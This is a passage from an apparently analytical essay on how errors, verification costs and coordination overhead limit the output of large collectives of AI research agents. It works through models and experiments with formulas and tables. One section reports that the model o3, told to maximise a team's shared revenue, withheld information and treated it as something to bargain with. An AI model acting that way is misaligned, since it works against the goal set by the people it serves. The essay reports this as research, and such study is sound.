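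Zhao tested this assumption on chains of simple arithmetic and found that it failed. In one experiment, the model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A second model did even worse on the opening steps of longer tasks. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. When Qwen3-8B started the second half as a new task, from the correct halfway value, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. So a collective may lose less work if it splits a long task into short pieces and someone checks each piece before the next agent starts.

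### A shared store of results

A collective also adds results to a common store that every agent can use. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models a system that generates candidate findings, checks them, keeps those that pass, and retrains on them. Each candidate is either correct and new, correct but already known, or wrong.

- M is the share of candidates that are correct and new.
- U is the share that are wrong.
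- r is the share of correct new candidates that the checker accepts.
- δ is the checker's false-positive rate, the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. (In the growth equation, the same letter stands for the productivity of each researcher.)

Out of N candidates, N × M are correct and new, and the checker accepts N × r × M of them. It also accepts N × δ × U wrong ones. The wrong share of the new entries is therefore

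δU / (rM + δU)

The number of candidates, N, cancels out, so generating more of them doesn't change the share of accepted candidates that are wrong. Running out of things to discover does change it. Suppose half of all candidates are wrong, and the checker accepts 90 percent of the correct ones and 2 percent of the wrong ones.

| Candidates that are correct and new (M) | Correct new entries per 100,000 candidates | Wrong entries per 100,000 candidates | Wrong share of new entries | False-positive rate needed to keep the wrong share at 10% |
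|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 2% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,000 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 92% | 0.02% |

Avestimehr and colleagues call this the "contamination trap". Wrong entries arrive at the same rate as before, while correct ones become rare. To keep the wrong share at or below some limit f, the false-positive rate must satisfy

δ ≤ rMf / (U(1 − f))

so every tenfold drop in M calls for a checker that is ten times stricter. An appendix to the paper adds that the effort worth spending on each check also goes up.

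The share of wrong entries matters more when new work depends on several entries at once. If an agent picks five entries at random from a store where 10 percent are wrong, all five are correct 59 percent of the time. If half the entries are wrong, that happens only 3 percent of the time.

### When agents find the same things

N cancels out only while candidates rarely duplicate each other, a situation that Avestimehr and colleagues call the sparse regime. Once several agents find the same thing, only the first find counts. If a candidate has probability q of being a particular finding, the chance that this finding enters the store at least once is

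1 − (1 − rq)^N

which levels off as N grows. Suppose there are 1,000 correct findings left, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming up, so that M starts at 10 percent. The other figures are the same as before.

| Candidates in one round | Correct new entries | Wrong entries | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 593 | 100 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 91% |

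The table counts a wrong result each time the checker accepts it, but wrong results can repeat too. If there were only 1,000 different ones, equally likely to come up, the store would eventually contain all of them and the share would level off at 50 percent. They would all get in because the model gives a wrong result a new 2 percent chance of passing each time an agent proposes it. A checker that always gave the same verdict on the same result wouldn't eventually accept them all.

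So a larger collective can have a larger share of errors in its store. But a smaller collective that kept searching among the same 1,000 findings would also reach 50 percent after 100,000 candidates, only more slowly. In this model, the share of errors depends on how thoroughly agents have searched an area rather than on how many agents searched it.

The paper also covers the more realistic case where a few findings are easy and many are hard. The number of distinct correct findings then grows as N^(1/α), where N is the number of candidates and α, which is greater than 1, describes how quickly the remaining findings become unlikely. If α is 2, 100 times as many candidates produce only ten times as many correct findings. If wrong results rarely repeat, their number still grows 100-fold, and a store that was 10 percent wrong becomes 53 percent wrong.

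These results come close to a ceiling only for a fixed set of possible findings. Even a perfect checker wouldn't help a collective that had found everything in that set. But a new method or a better model can open up a new area, where M is high again. Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that NOVA leaves out conceptual reframing and new kinds of measurement. For AI research, the important question is whether the collective opens up new areas as fast as it exhausts old ones. Economists ask the same question when they estimate how fast ideas get harder to find.

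### Retraining on accepted results

When a system retrains on its stored results, it becomes more likely to generate similar ones. If nothing pulls it back towards its original behaviour, this bias compounds with each round of retraining. A correct finding that the system could have made at the start can then become so unlikely that the system never makes it.

Suppose a collective has a 10 percent chance of finding a particular idea in the first round, and each round of retraining halves that chance. The chances shrink so fast that the collective has an 81 percent chance of never finding the idea, however long it runs. For a larger collective with ten times as many candidates per round, that figure falls to about 13 percent, because more agents get to try before the search narrows.

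An anchor prevents this narrowing by pulling the system towards a fixed starting point at each update, for example by mixing in original training data. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that, as long as the push from each round of retraining is limited, the probability of generating any given result stays within a fixed factor of its probability at that starting point. Any advantage a result gained in earlier rounds fades instead of multiplying. An anchored system eventually finds everything that its starting point could generate if the number of possible findings is finite, the system retains everything it finds, the checker never accepts a wrong result, and every correct result has at least some minimum chance of passing. The proof gives no estimate of how long this takes, and the system still cannot find what its starting point could never generate.

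Retraining can also spread errors. If the checker accepts a wrong result, the system may learn to produce that result and similar ones more often. An anchor limits this spread, but the wrong result stays in the store. The requirement that the checker never accept a wrong result is also hard to meet outside fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

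One way to get a stricter checker is to have several agents review each result. This helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose n reviewers are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. The formula compares how much the average opinion varies by chance. Averaging cancels out the errors that reviewers make separately, but not the ones they make together. With ρ at 0.3, ten reviewers are worth 2.7 independent ones, a hundred are worth 3.26, and a thousand are worth 3.33. The total can never exceed 1/ρ.

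Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ for language models that judge text. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

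Other panels had similar results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel still did better than any single judge in it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. A research collective made of copies of one model would probably have a correlation closer to the same-family figure of 0.53, which implies a limit of about 1.9 independent judges.

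This ceiling limits how sure a collective can be about one result, but not how many results it can produce. With ρ at 0.3, five reviewers are already equivalent to 2.3 independent ones. A collective with a thousand reviewers should therefore split them into groups of five to check 200 results, instead of having everyone check the same one.

The ceiling matters more when a collective needs a very low false-positive rate, as in the contamination trap. Suppose each reviewer accepts 2 percent of wrong results, and a result needs approval from two of them. If their errors were independent, both would accept 0.04 percent of wrong results. With a correlation of 0.3, both would accept 0.63 percent, about 16 times as many.

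However, the formula assumes that every pair of reviewers is about equally correlated, and the answer depends on what the reviewers are supposed to estimate. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) studied a panel of 32 models on three language tasks. The panel was worth only about two independent votes at picking the right answer. At reproducing the spread of people's answers, it was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 human opinions. By a measure of how varied its errors were, it was worth between 4.2 and 6.5.

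Li and colleagues also found that the choice of judges can matter more than their number. In panels of five or seven, they replaced at most two top-ranked judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes. This raised the measure of variety by 25 to 56 percent, and the panels became slightly more accurate.

Reviewers' errors can also become less correlated if the reviewers look at different evidence instead of all reading the same text. In the earlier example of the faulty scoring script, an agent that wrote its own script would have had a good chance of noticing the bug, even if it ran on the same model as the others.

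### Errors that someone finds later

In the basic chain model a single mistake is fatal, and NOVA never removes an entry from its store, so neither model allows errors to be corrected later. This is the assumption that least fits real research, because researchers find many errors only after others have started to use the results. Allowing for later correction changes the long-run outcome of both models.

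In a chain of agents, the next agent may notice what the last one got wrong. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that an agent can repeat an error it receives, correct it, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose each agent spoils a correct result 1 percent of the time and corrects a wrong one 10 percent of the time. After 100 agents, the result is wrong 9 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent if nobody corrects anything. After 10,000 agents it is still wrong 9 percent of the time. If a is the chance of spoiling a correct result and b is the chance of correcting a wrong one, the share of wrong results settles at

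a / (a + b)

So even a modest ability to correct errors turns a loss that grows with the length of the chain into a fixed one.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into teams of agents and measured how much each agent amplified or weakened them. They combined these measurements to predict how strongly an error would affect the team's final answer. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual effects (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical model that did not account for individual agents.

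Removing errors can also make a shared store more accurate over time. In the worst row of the contamination table, each round of 100,000 candidates adds 90 correct entries and 1,000 wrong ones. Without removal, the store stays 92 percent wrong. If agents find and delete a tenth of the wrong entries each round, the number of wrong entries levels off at 10,000, because deletions then match additions. Correct entries keep accumulating, so the store is 53 percent wrong after 100 rounds and 10 percent wrong after 1,000, provided that correct findings keep coming at the same rate. But deleting an entry doesn't repair the work that agents have already built on it, so the collective also needs records of which results relied on which.

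The amount of work lost to an error before it is found depends on how agents find it. If each use of a wrong result has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, agents will use it about 100 times on average before one notices. A larger collective reaches that point sooner but loses the same amount of work per error, so the total loss grows in proportion to the number of errors. Some errors may be invisible to every copy of the model, and no amount of use will expose them.

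The outcome is different if exposing an error takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose only a month-long training run can reveal that a result was wrong. If agents use the result once a day, ten agents will have used it 300 times by the end of the month, and a thousand will have used it 30,000 times. The loss per error then grows with the number of agents that rely on each result. If both that number and the number of errors grow in proportion to the collective, the share of work lost also rises with size. NOVA can't show this effect because it leaves out delays in checking.

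## What checking costs as agents are added

Agents can catch errors before others use them, but the time they spend checking can't go into new results. Whether checking reduces output by a constant fraction or caps it depends on how the checking time per result changes as agents are added. Suppose a result takes one hour to make and some extra time to check, for a total of h hours. N agents then finish N/h results per hour. If h stays the same, output grows in proportion to N. If h grows as fast as N, output levels off, and if h grows faster than N, adding agents reduces output. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless a source is cited.

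### Checks that cost the same for every result

Many checks involve one result at a time, such as rerunning an experiment or testing a piece of code. If each check takes v hours, output per hour is

N / (1 + v)

If checking each result takes half an hour, it uses a third of the labour. A thousand agents then finish 667 results per hour, and 10,000 finish 6,667. Even if each check took nine hours, or 90 percent of the labour, a company could match the output it would have had without checking by running ten times as many agents.

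Like any proportional loss, this overhead slows progress but doesn't change the parallelization exponent λ. If λ is 0.4, nine hours of checking per result would slow progress by 60 percent, but doubling the number of agents would still make progress 32 percent faster, the same gain as without checking.

The size of v depends partly on how reliable the agents are. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives a formula for how often someone has to check a long chain of steps so that each stretch between checks has an 80 percent chance of being error-free. An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right needs a check every 22 steps, and one that gets 99.9 percent right needs one every 223. Better models therefore reduce the overhead, while running more copies of the same model doesn't change it.

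Avestimehr and colleagues use similar arithmetic in an appendix to *NOVA*. With a budget B, a cost c to generate each candidate finding and a cost τ to check it, a system can generate and check B / (c + τ) candidates. Doubling the budget doubles the number of discoveries, as long as agents rarely find the same thing twice. If generating a candidate costs $1 and checking it costs $20, halving the cost of generation yields 2 percent more candidates, while halving the cost of checking yields 91 percent more.

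The appendix also gives two reasons why each check might take more work. Longer results may take disproportionately long to check. If the time rises with the square of the length, a result ten times as long takes 100 times as long to check. A large collective that combined its work into longer and longer results would then spend a growing share of its effort on checking.

The other reason is the contamination trap, in which the checker's false-positive rate must fall tenfold when the share of candidates that are correct and new falls tenfold. If doubling the effort on each check halves the false-positive rate, each check then needs ten times the effort. The collective also has to check ten times as many candidates per discovery, so the total checking effort per discovery rises a hundredfold. Under a rule of thumb in the appendix, which balances the harm from accepted errors against the effort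 of checking, the effort per check would rise only about threefold, but the store would then contain a larger share of errors.

### A fixed group of checkers

If people have to approve every result, the number of people limits how many results can be approved. Twenty people who each work 40 hours a week and spend two hours on each result can approve 400 results a week. If each agent produces ten results a week, 40 agents produce all the results those people can approve, and a company with the same twenty people and 10,000 agents would get no more results approved.

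Better agents can raise this ceiling without removing it. In Liang's model, people have to specify what they want, split up the task, check the output and correct errors, and the effort each of these takes grows in proportion to the amount of work. In one pair of simulations, using more capable agents that fixed most of their own mistakes cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision. With a fixed staff, that would raise the ceiling by a factor of 2.3.

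Liang assumes in the model that human effort grows this way, so the simulations don't test whether it does. Liang acknowledges that automated tests or formal proofs could stop the checking effort from growing with the size of the task. People would still have to specify the novel parts, since an agent may be able to recognise a correct answer without knowing what it is. But the model leaves out agents that set their own goals, and the later stages of a fast takeoff would probably rely on such agents to choose research directions.

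Software and agents can create the same kind of bottleneck. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had several hundred agents at a time work on a web browser. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin reports that all their work initially had to pass through one "integrator" agent responsible for quality. Hundreds of agents were soon waiting for it, so the team removed it. Requiring every saved change to be completely correct also slowed the work, because a single typo could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way.

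The team then let agents save work with small errors. According to Lin, other agents fixed these errors quickly, and the error rate stayed "small and constant". Lin suggests that such a system should tolerate some errors and have an agent clean up a copy of the code before each release. This is encouraging evidence that a group of agents can avoid a ceiling on its speedup by checking later instead of checking less, but Lin doesn't give the error rate, and the browser was far from finished.

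Computing power can also limit how many results a company can confirm. If only a large training run can show whether an improvement works in a frontier model, and the company has enough computing power for 50 such runs a month, it can test at most 50 improvements individually in that month. It can test more in batches. If a batch of 1,000 changes contains one bad change, repeatedly halving the batch finds it in about ten more runs. Batching works less well when many of the changes are bad or when they cause problems only in combination.

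### Checking a sample

The 20 people could also check one result in 20, which would let them keep up with the 8,000 results a week that 800 agents produce. But if a tenth of the results are wrong, the checkers would see only about 40 of the 800 wrong results each week, and the other roughly 760 would go into use.

Random samples are much better at finding a fault that affects many results. If a faulty script spoils 1 percent of results, a sample of 400 has a 98 percent chance of including at least one spoiled result. If it spoils 0.1 percent, the chance is 33 percent. These chances are almost the same for 1,000 agents as for 100,000, so a fixed number of people can watch for widespread faults however many agents there are, provided they recognise a fault when they see it.

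Checkers could do better than checking a random sample by starting with the most important or most doubtful results. Avestimehr and colleagues point out that there is no general rule for dividing a budget between generating candidates and checking some of them, because the best division depends on how well the system can rank the candidates beforehand.

Automation is another way to raise the limit on how many agents can be checked. If software can settle 95 percent of cases and people handle the rest, the same 20 people can again keep up with 800 agents. Most errors that get through are then ones the software wrongly accepted. If agents can do all the checking, the number of checkers grows with the number of agents, so checking takes a constant share of the total work.

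### Checking every result against all the others

Some errors appear only when results are combined. Two changes to a training recipe might each improve a model on their own but make it worse together. There are 4,950 possible pairs among 100 changes, and 499,500 among 1,000.

Suppose agents have to compare each result with the work of every other agent, and each comparison takes a hours. The checking time per result is then about aN hours, and output per hour is

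N / (1 + aN)

which never exceeds 1/a. If a comparison takes 3.6 seconds, or 0.001 hours, 1,000 agents finish 500 results per hour and 10,000 finish 909. No number of agents can finish 1,000. Faster comparisons raise this ceiling, but only making them free would remove it.

Comparing each result with 100 others chosen at random would make the amount of checking proportional to the number of agents again. But it would catch only about 2 percent of the conflicts among 10,000 agents and 0.2 percent among 100,000.

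Dividing the work into modules is a better solution. Suppose 10,000 agents form 100 modules of 100 agents each. Each agent compares its result with the 100 results in its module and with 100 short descriptions of what the modules need from one another. That takes 12 minutes per result instead of ten hours, and output rises from 909 to 8,333 results per hour. Modules can also contain smaller modules. With a million agents in six levels of ten, each result might need only 60 comparisons, which would take less than four minutes.

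But this only works if each error stays inside one module. Such a system would have missed the faulty scoring script in the invented collective, because every module used the script and its description looked correct.

### When more agents reduce output

In some systems, output falls once the number of workers passes a certain point. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, describes this with the universal scalability law, a formula for how much work N computer processors do compared with one:

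N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

- σ (sigma) measures time lost waiting for something that only one worker can use at a time.
- κ (kappa) measures time lost keeping everyone's copies of shared information consistent, which takes exchanges between pairs of workers.

If κ is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, and output levels off at 1/σ. If κ is above zero, output peaks when N is √((1 − σ)/κ) and then falls. Gunther compares the κ term to Brooks's law that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

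This formula differs from the previous one in how fast the work per result grows. Comparing a new result with every other agent's work takes time proportional to N. If each new result instead requires every pair of agents to compare their work again, the time per result grows with N².

With σ at 0.01 and κ at 0.00001, output peaks at about 315 agents, which together produce as much as 61 agents would if they made no errors and needed no checking. The table compares this effective scale of 61 with those of the other arrangements.

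| Agents | Half an hour of checking per result | Twenty people approve everything | Agents compare each result with all others | Universal scalability law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 40 | 91 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 667 | 40 | 500 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 6,667 | 40 | 909 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 66,667 | 40 | 990 | 1 |

The κ term is easy to miss in a small test. It reduces the work done by 100 agents from that of 50 to that of 48, a difference few experiments could detect. For 10,000 agents, the reduction is from 99 to 9. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), which discusses the law for both robot groups and computers, notes that researchers other than Gunther have largely ignored what happens beyond the peak.

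Under these conditions, a sensible company would split 10,000 agents into smaller groups. 100 separate groups of 100 would do the work of about 4,800 agents. But separate groups can't use each other's findings and may repeat each other's work, so splitting them would cause losses of its own.

Cursor's first attempt at coordination shows how large σ can be. Its agents claimed tasks in a shared file that only one agent could edit at a time, and Lin reports that 20 agents slowed to the throughput of one to three agents. If the true figure was two and κ was zero, σ was about 0.47, and adding more agents could not have raised throughput much above that of two. The team solved the problem by having planning agents divide the project into parts and hand out tasks, and by giving each worker its own copy of the code.

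### How a growing overhead changes λ

Between a proportional cost and a ceiling, checking lowers λ. If the hours per result grow in proportion to N^γ, output grows as N^(1−γ), and λ becomes

λ(1 − γ)

Suppose each tenfold increase in agents doubles the hours per result. This lowers λ from 0.4 to 0.28, as the intermediate error loss does. If hours per result grow in proportion to the number of agents (γ = 1), λ falls to zero and adding agents no longer speeds up research.

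In the growth model with β at 0.3, progress stops accelerating once λ falls to 0.3. For λ to fall that far, the hours per result must grow by 78 percent with each tenfold increase in agents. If a single agent needed no checking, 100 agents would then spend 68 percent of their labour on checking, 10,000 would spend 90 percent, and a million would spend 97 percent. A company could look for this trend long before it reached a million agents.

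With the nested modules described above, by contrast, each tenfold increase adds ten comparisons, or 36 seconds, to each result. λ would barely change.

### Which pattern fits AI research

Experiments with small teams have found several of these patterns, largely because the tasks differ in how much agents depend on one another. The experiments mostly measure coordination rather than checking, but the same formulas apply to both.

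Adding agents helps when they work on independent parts of a task. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) assigned the parts in advance and timed how long teams took. Larger teams sped up highly parallel tasks the most and barely sped up tasks whose steps depended on one another. Amdahl's law gave an upper limit on the speedups.

Losses are much larger when each agent has only some of the information. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compared such teams to a single agent that had all of it. Teams of two performed 15 to 49 percent worse than the single agent, and teams of 50 performed 80 to 100 percent worse on the harder tasks. But these tasks force agents to share information, and a research collective could avoid many such tasks by giving one agent all the information.

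Two studies reported a best team size. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had agents work together on exam questions. On one algebra test, accuracy rose from 61 percent with two agents to 73 percent with four, then fell to 65 percent with eight. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) gave web development tasks to teams of 1 to 32 agents and found that each agent processed the least text in teams of around eight. The amount may rise in larger teams because the number of pairs of agents grows, from 28 in a team of eight to 496 in a team of 32. But the larger teams didn't necessarily finish less work.

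Wu and colleagues then tried sending most communication through a coordinator. Quality was competitive and cost was similar to other systems, but the work took longer. A coordinator reduces the number of connections between agents, but work can be delayed waiting for it.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) found that a measure of coordination overhead stayed at about 0.18 as self-organising groups grew from 64 to 256 agents, and the quality of the work didn't change significantly. However, about 45 percent of the 256 agents chose to do nothing, so only around 140 were working. The overhead may have stayed flat partly because the groups had more agents than they could use.

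*AIRA_2* (2026) is closer to the question because its agents do AI research. It fits a formula to their performance, with diminishing returns to both the number of agents and running time. The formula always rises with more agents, so the fit can't show whether performance would eventually fall. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a more useful test, which uses a small pilot to estimate how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. One of the test's two parameters is close to zero if there is a hard ceiling and above zero if more agents still help. But as the κ example shows, a small pilot may miss losses that only matter in large groups.

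The best evidence that organisation can change the pattern comes from Cursor's later work. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares an old and a new system on the same task, rebuilding the database program SQLite from its manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' changes in under two hours, and the rate was still rising when the team paused it. In that system, 1,173 different agents had edited the file with the most conflicts. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80 percent of a hidden set of tests.

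Cursor made several changes at once, so the comparison can't show how much each one helped. Planners made sure each question was decided in only one part of the project, neutral agents resolved conflicts, and the system blocked changes to overgrown files until an agent had split them up. Reviewers with different information looked for errors, and this cost much less than the work they reviewed. The old system saved changes about 70 times as fast as the new one, so a group of agents can look extremely productive while most of them are undoing each other's work.

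AI research probably combines these patterns. Agents can check small experiments separately, so the amount of checking should grow roughly in proportion to the number of agents. Shared code and tests can be modular, as in Cursor's project. But the parts of a neural network are harder to separate than the parts of a database, because a change to the training data can affect everything the model does. Improvements also have to be combined in a few large training runs, which is where a ceiling is most likely, if one exists.

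### The pressure to skip checks

A company that can't check every result can use some unchecked rather than slow down, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that many companies will. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows. Having a person verify the outcome costs more when experts are expensive and when it takes a long time to find out whether the work was right. If AI is cheaper than a worker but verification costs more than a company is willing to pay, the company profits by using the AI's work unchecked.

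In this model, the damage from unchecked work is

(1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where L is the amount of AI labour, s is the share that people can verify, and τ is how closely the AI's work matches what people want. With 10,000 agents, s at 20 percent and τ at 90 percent, the damage equals the work of 800 agents. It grows in proportion to the number of agents as long as the two shares stay the same.

But Catalini and colleagues expect s to fall, because AI labour can grow with computing power while experts have limited time. If experts can verify only a fixed amount of work, s falls in proportion as L rises, and the amount of verified work stops growing. The number of experts could also shrink, because automation removes the junior jobs in which people gain experience. Using AI to verify AI would make s look higher, but Catalini and colleagues warn that shared blind spots would let errors through. They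 don't estimate the size of any of these effects.

The earlier example shows why a company would be tempted to skip checks. If 20 people have to approve everything, 10,000 agents do the work of 40. If the company uses all results unchecked, it gets more done as long as more than 0.4 percent of the agents' work is usable. Even if errors ruined 90 percent of it, the agents would do the work of 1,000. A company that cared only about speed would therefore drop the approval rule. This means a shortage of human checkers is unlikely to limit the speedup unless the company values safety enough to accept the delay or the law requires human approval.

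Catalini and colleagues write about the whole economy, where the harm from a company's mistakes can often fall on others. An AI company that builds on its own wrong results loses time and computing power, so it has a stronger reason to check them. It has less reason to check for problems that would mainly harm people outside the company, such as dangerous behaviour in a model that otherwise performs well.

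## Experiments on errors in agent teams and simulated populations

Researchers have started to measure errors in groups of AI agents, mostly in teams of fewer than 20 and in a few cases in populations of several hundred. The results are good evidence that agents adopt one another's mistakes and bad habits. They are weaker evidence on whether larger groups lose a larger share of their work to errors, because the experiments that compare group sizes mostly measure something else.

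### Five ways to organise a small team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents each work alone, and a final step combines their answers.
- In a centralized team, a coordinator hands out work, checks what comes back and writes the answer.
- In a decentralized team, the agents debate until they settle on an answer.
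- A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the agents message each other.

The paper's newest version covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, up from 180 in an earlier version. Most teams had three agents, plus a coordinator if the structure called for one. They ran on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. The six kinds of task were web research, financial analysis, office work, fixing software, using a command line and crafting objects in the game Minecraft. The table shows how much each kind of team raised or lowered the success rate on four of these kinds of task.

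| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% | +73% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% | −2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −41% | −39% |

Financial questions divide easily, because one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. In Minecraft, every crafting step uses up materials that later steps may need, so the agents can't work separately. On average across all six kinds of task, the teams did about as well as single agents.

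Every trial had about the same total budget for reasoning, so three agents had to share what a single agent had to itself. The experiment therefore tests whether it helps to split a given amount of reasoning among several agents. A company that runs more copies also uses more reasoning in total, so these results don't show how much faster it would get by adding agents.

The same problem affects the comparison of team sizes. Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents with two Google models. With the weaker model, performance peaked at seven agents, and with the stronger one, debating teams peaked at a smaller size. A fixed budget makes such a peak more likely, because each agent in a larger team can do less reasoning.

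Larger teams also needed more turns to finish a task. A curve fitted to the results implies that a team of ten would take about 157 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Ten agents working separately would finish ten tasks in about 72 turns in total. The estimate is rough because the curve combines different team structures and the main experiments used only three or four agents. Still, it is another reason to have agents work separately where the task allows it.

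### What the 17-fold error figure measures

Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralized ones, with a single agent set at 1. They attribute the gap to independent agents' mistakes going straight into the final answer, whereas a coordinator catches some mistakes first.

Independent agents exchange no messages, so they can't pick up mistakes from one another. The 17.2 figure therefore doesn't measure how much errors multiply as they pass from agent to agent, though it could easily be read that way.

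Single agents failed in 53 percent of trials and independent teams in 63 percent, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17.2 times. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why this ratio has to be small. If several agents each handle part of a task and their errors are independent, the ratio can't exceed the number of agents, so a team of three can fail at most three times as often as a single agent.

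Kim and colleagues instead got the 17.2 by analyzing the text in the agents' work records. They estimated one such number for each team structure and applied it to all six kinds of task. Once they controlled for other features of the teams, the number had no statistically significant effect on success.

The paper's counts of factual errors are more useful. Teams whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6 percent more. Single agents lost track of something they had already established in 16 to 25 percent of cases, and centralized teams did so in 8 percent. Errors also seemed to spread in hybrid teams, which made slightly more numerical mistakes than single agents. Kim and colleagues attribute this to rounding errors that passed between agents. Hybrid teams also misread messages or had similar mix-ups in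 12 percent of cases. On balance, communication removed more errors than it spread, at least in teams this small.

### From 10 agents to 20

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, doubled the size of a team and gave the larger team twice as many chances to act. In their game, 100 pieces of information start divided among ten agents. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces. A public directory shows who holds what, and agents can ask for or send information without penalty. They have 20 rounds and are told to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asks, shares and submits completes about 204 tasks.

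Yadav and colleagues tested eight models, first with ten agents and then with 20. Dividing the number of completed tasks by the number of agents gives these results:

| Model | Tasks per agent in a team of 10 | Tasks per agent in a team of 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.1 | 14.6 | −9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.2 | 10.2 | −23% |
| o3-mini | 10.3 | 9.4 | −9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.4 | 4.1 | −52% |
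| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 6.1 | −19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.4 | −13% |
| o3 | 3.4 | 3.7 | +7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.2 | 1.4 | +14% |
| Simple program | 20.4 | 20.0 | −2% |

The paper itself reports a much steeper fall in "pipeline efficiency" for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 99.8 percent with ten agents to 73.2 percent with 20, but the two percentages aren't comparable. The ten-agent figure is the share of tasks submitted out of those the agents had the information to complete. The 20-agent figure matches the number of completed tasks divided by 400, roughly the most that 20 agents could finish. Dividing the tasks completed by ten agents by their corresponding maximum of 200 gives 80.5 percent, so the real fall was 7.3 percentage points.

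For most models, doubling the team increased total output but didn't double it. If every further doubling had the same effect as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times as many agents would do 7.3 times as much work. That would be worse than a proportional loss, but milder than the intermediate case in which each tenfold increase halves the surviving share. Two team sizes are too few to tell whether the pattern would continue. The apparent collapse of DeepSeek-R1 is also uncertain, because its results varied a lot between runs.

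Much of these losses came from agents that withheld information, and little came from factual errors. The model o3 reached only 17 percent of the maximum in teams of ten, but 95 percent when the software answered every request automatically. In its private reasoning, o3 often treated information as something to bargain with. When the experimenters added a small bonus for sharing, its output nearly tripled. An experimenter who measured only output could therefore have blamed errors for a loss caused by poor cooperation.

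### Errors in a source that everyone uses

Yu and colleagues, whose method for predicting how errors travel through a team was mentioned earlier, also measured how much damage the errors did. Their agents answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers put an error into either the material that every agent received or the input of just one agent, and repeated this for six ways of organising the team and three models.

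Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when every agent received the error, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent did. So the teams coped fairly well with one misinformed member but not with a wrong source they all relied on. The faulty scoring script in the invented research collective was a shared source of this kind.

The loss of accuracy also depended on how the team worked together. With one model, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 percent in a team where all the agents were connected, but only from 34 to 28 percent in a team that went through rounds of feedback. The largest of the three models had the highest accuracy before the experimenters added errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared material.

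As with the faulty script, a large loss from a shared source implies a ceiling only if the fraction lost rises with the size of the group. Yu and colleagues didn't compare teams of different sizes in these tests.

They did find that repairs can take little effort once somebody knows where the problem started. In one test, they disabled part of one agent's role, which made other agents' output worse too. Their method identified the right agent 77 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a simpler method that looked at each agent separately. In a related test, restoring one agent's instructions raised accuracy from 17 to 31 percent, close to the 32 percent achieved by a team with no faults.

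Spotting errors from messages alone is harder. Ganguly and colleagues tried to predict which final answers were wrong in teams of four small models. Accounting for how the agents responded to one another improved the predictions by only about 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This makes records like the ledger in Maier's study more valuable.

### When no agent is responsible for the whole

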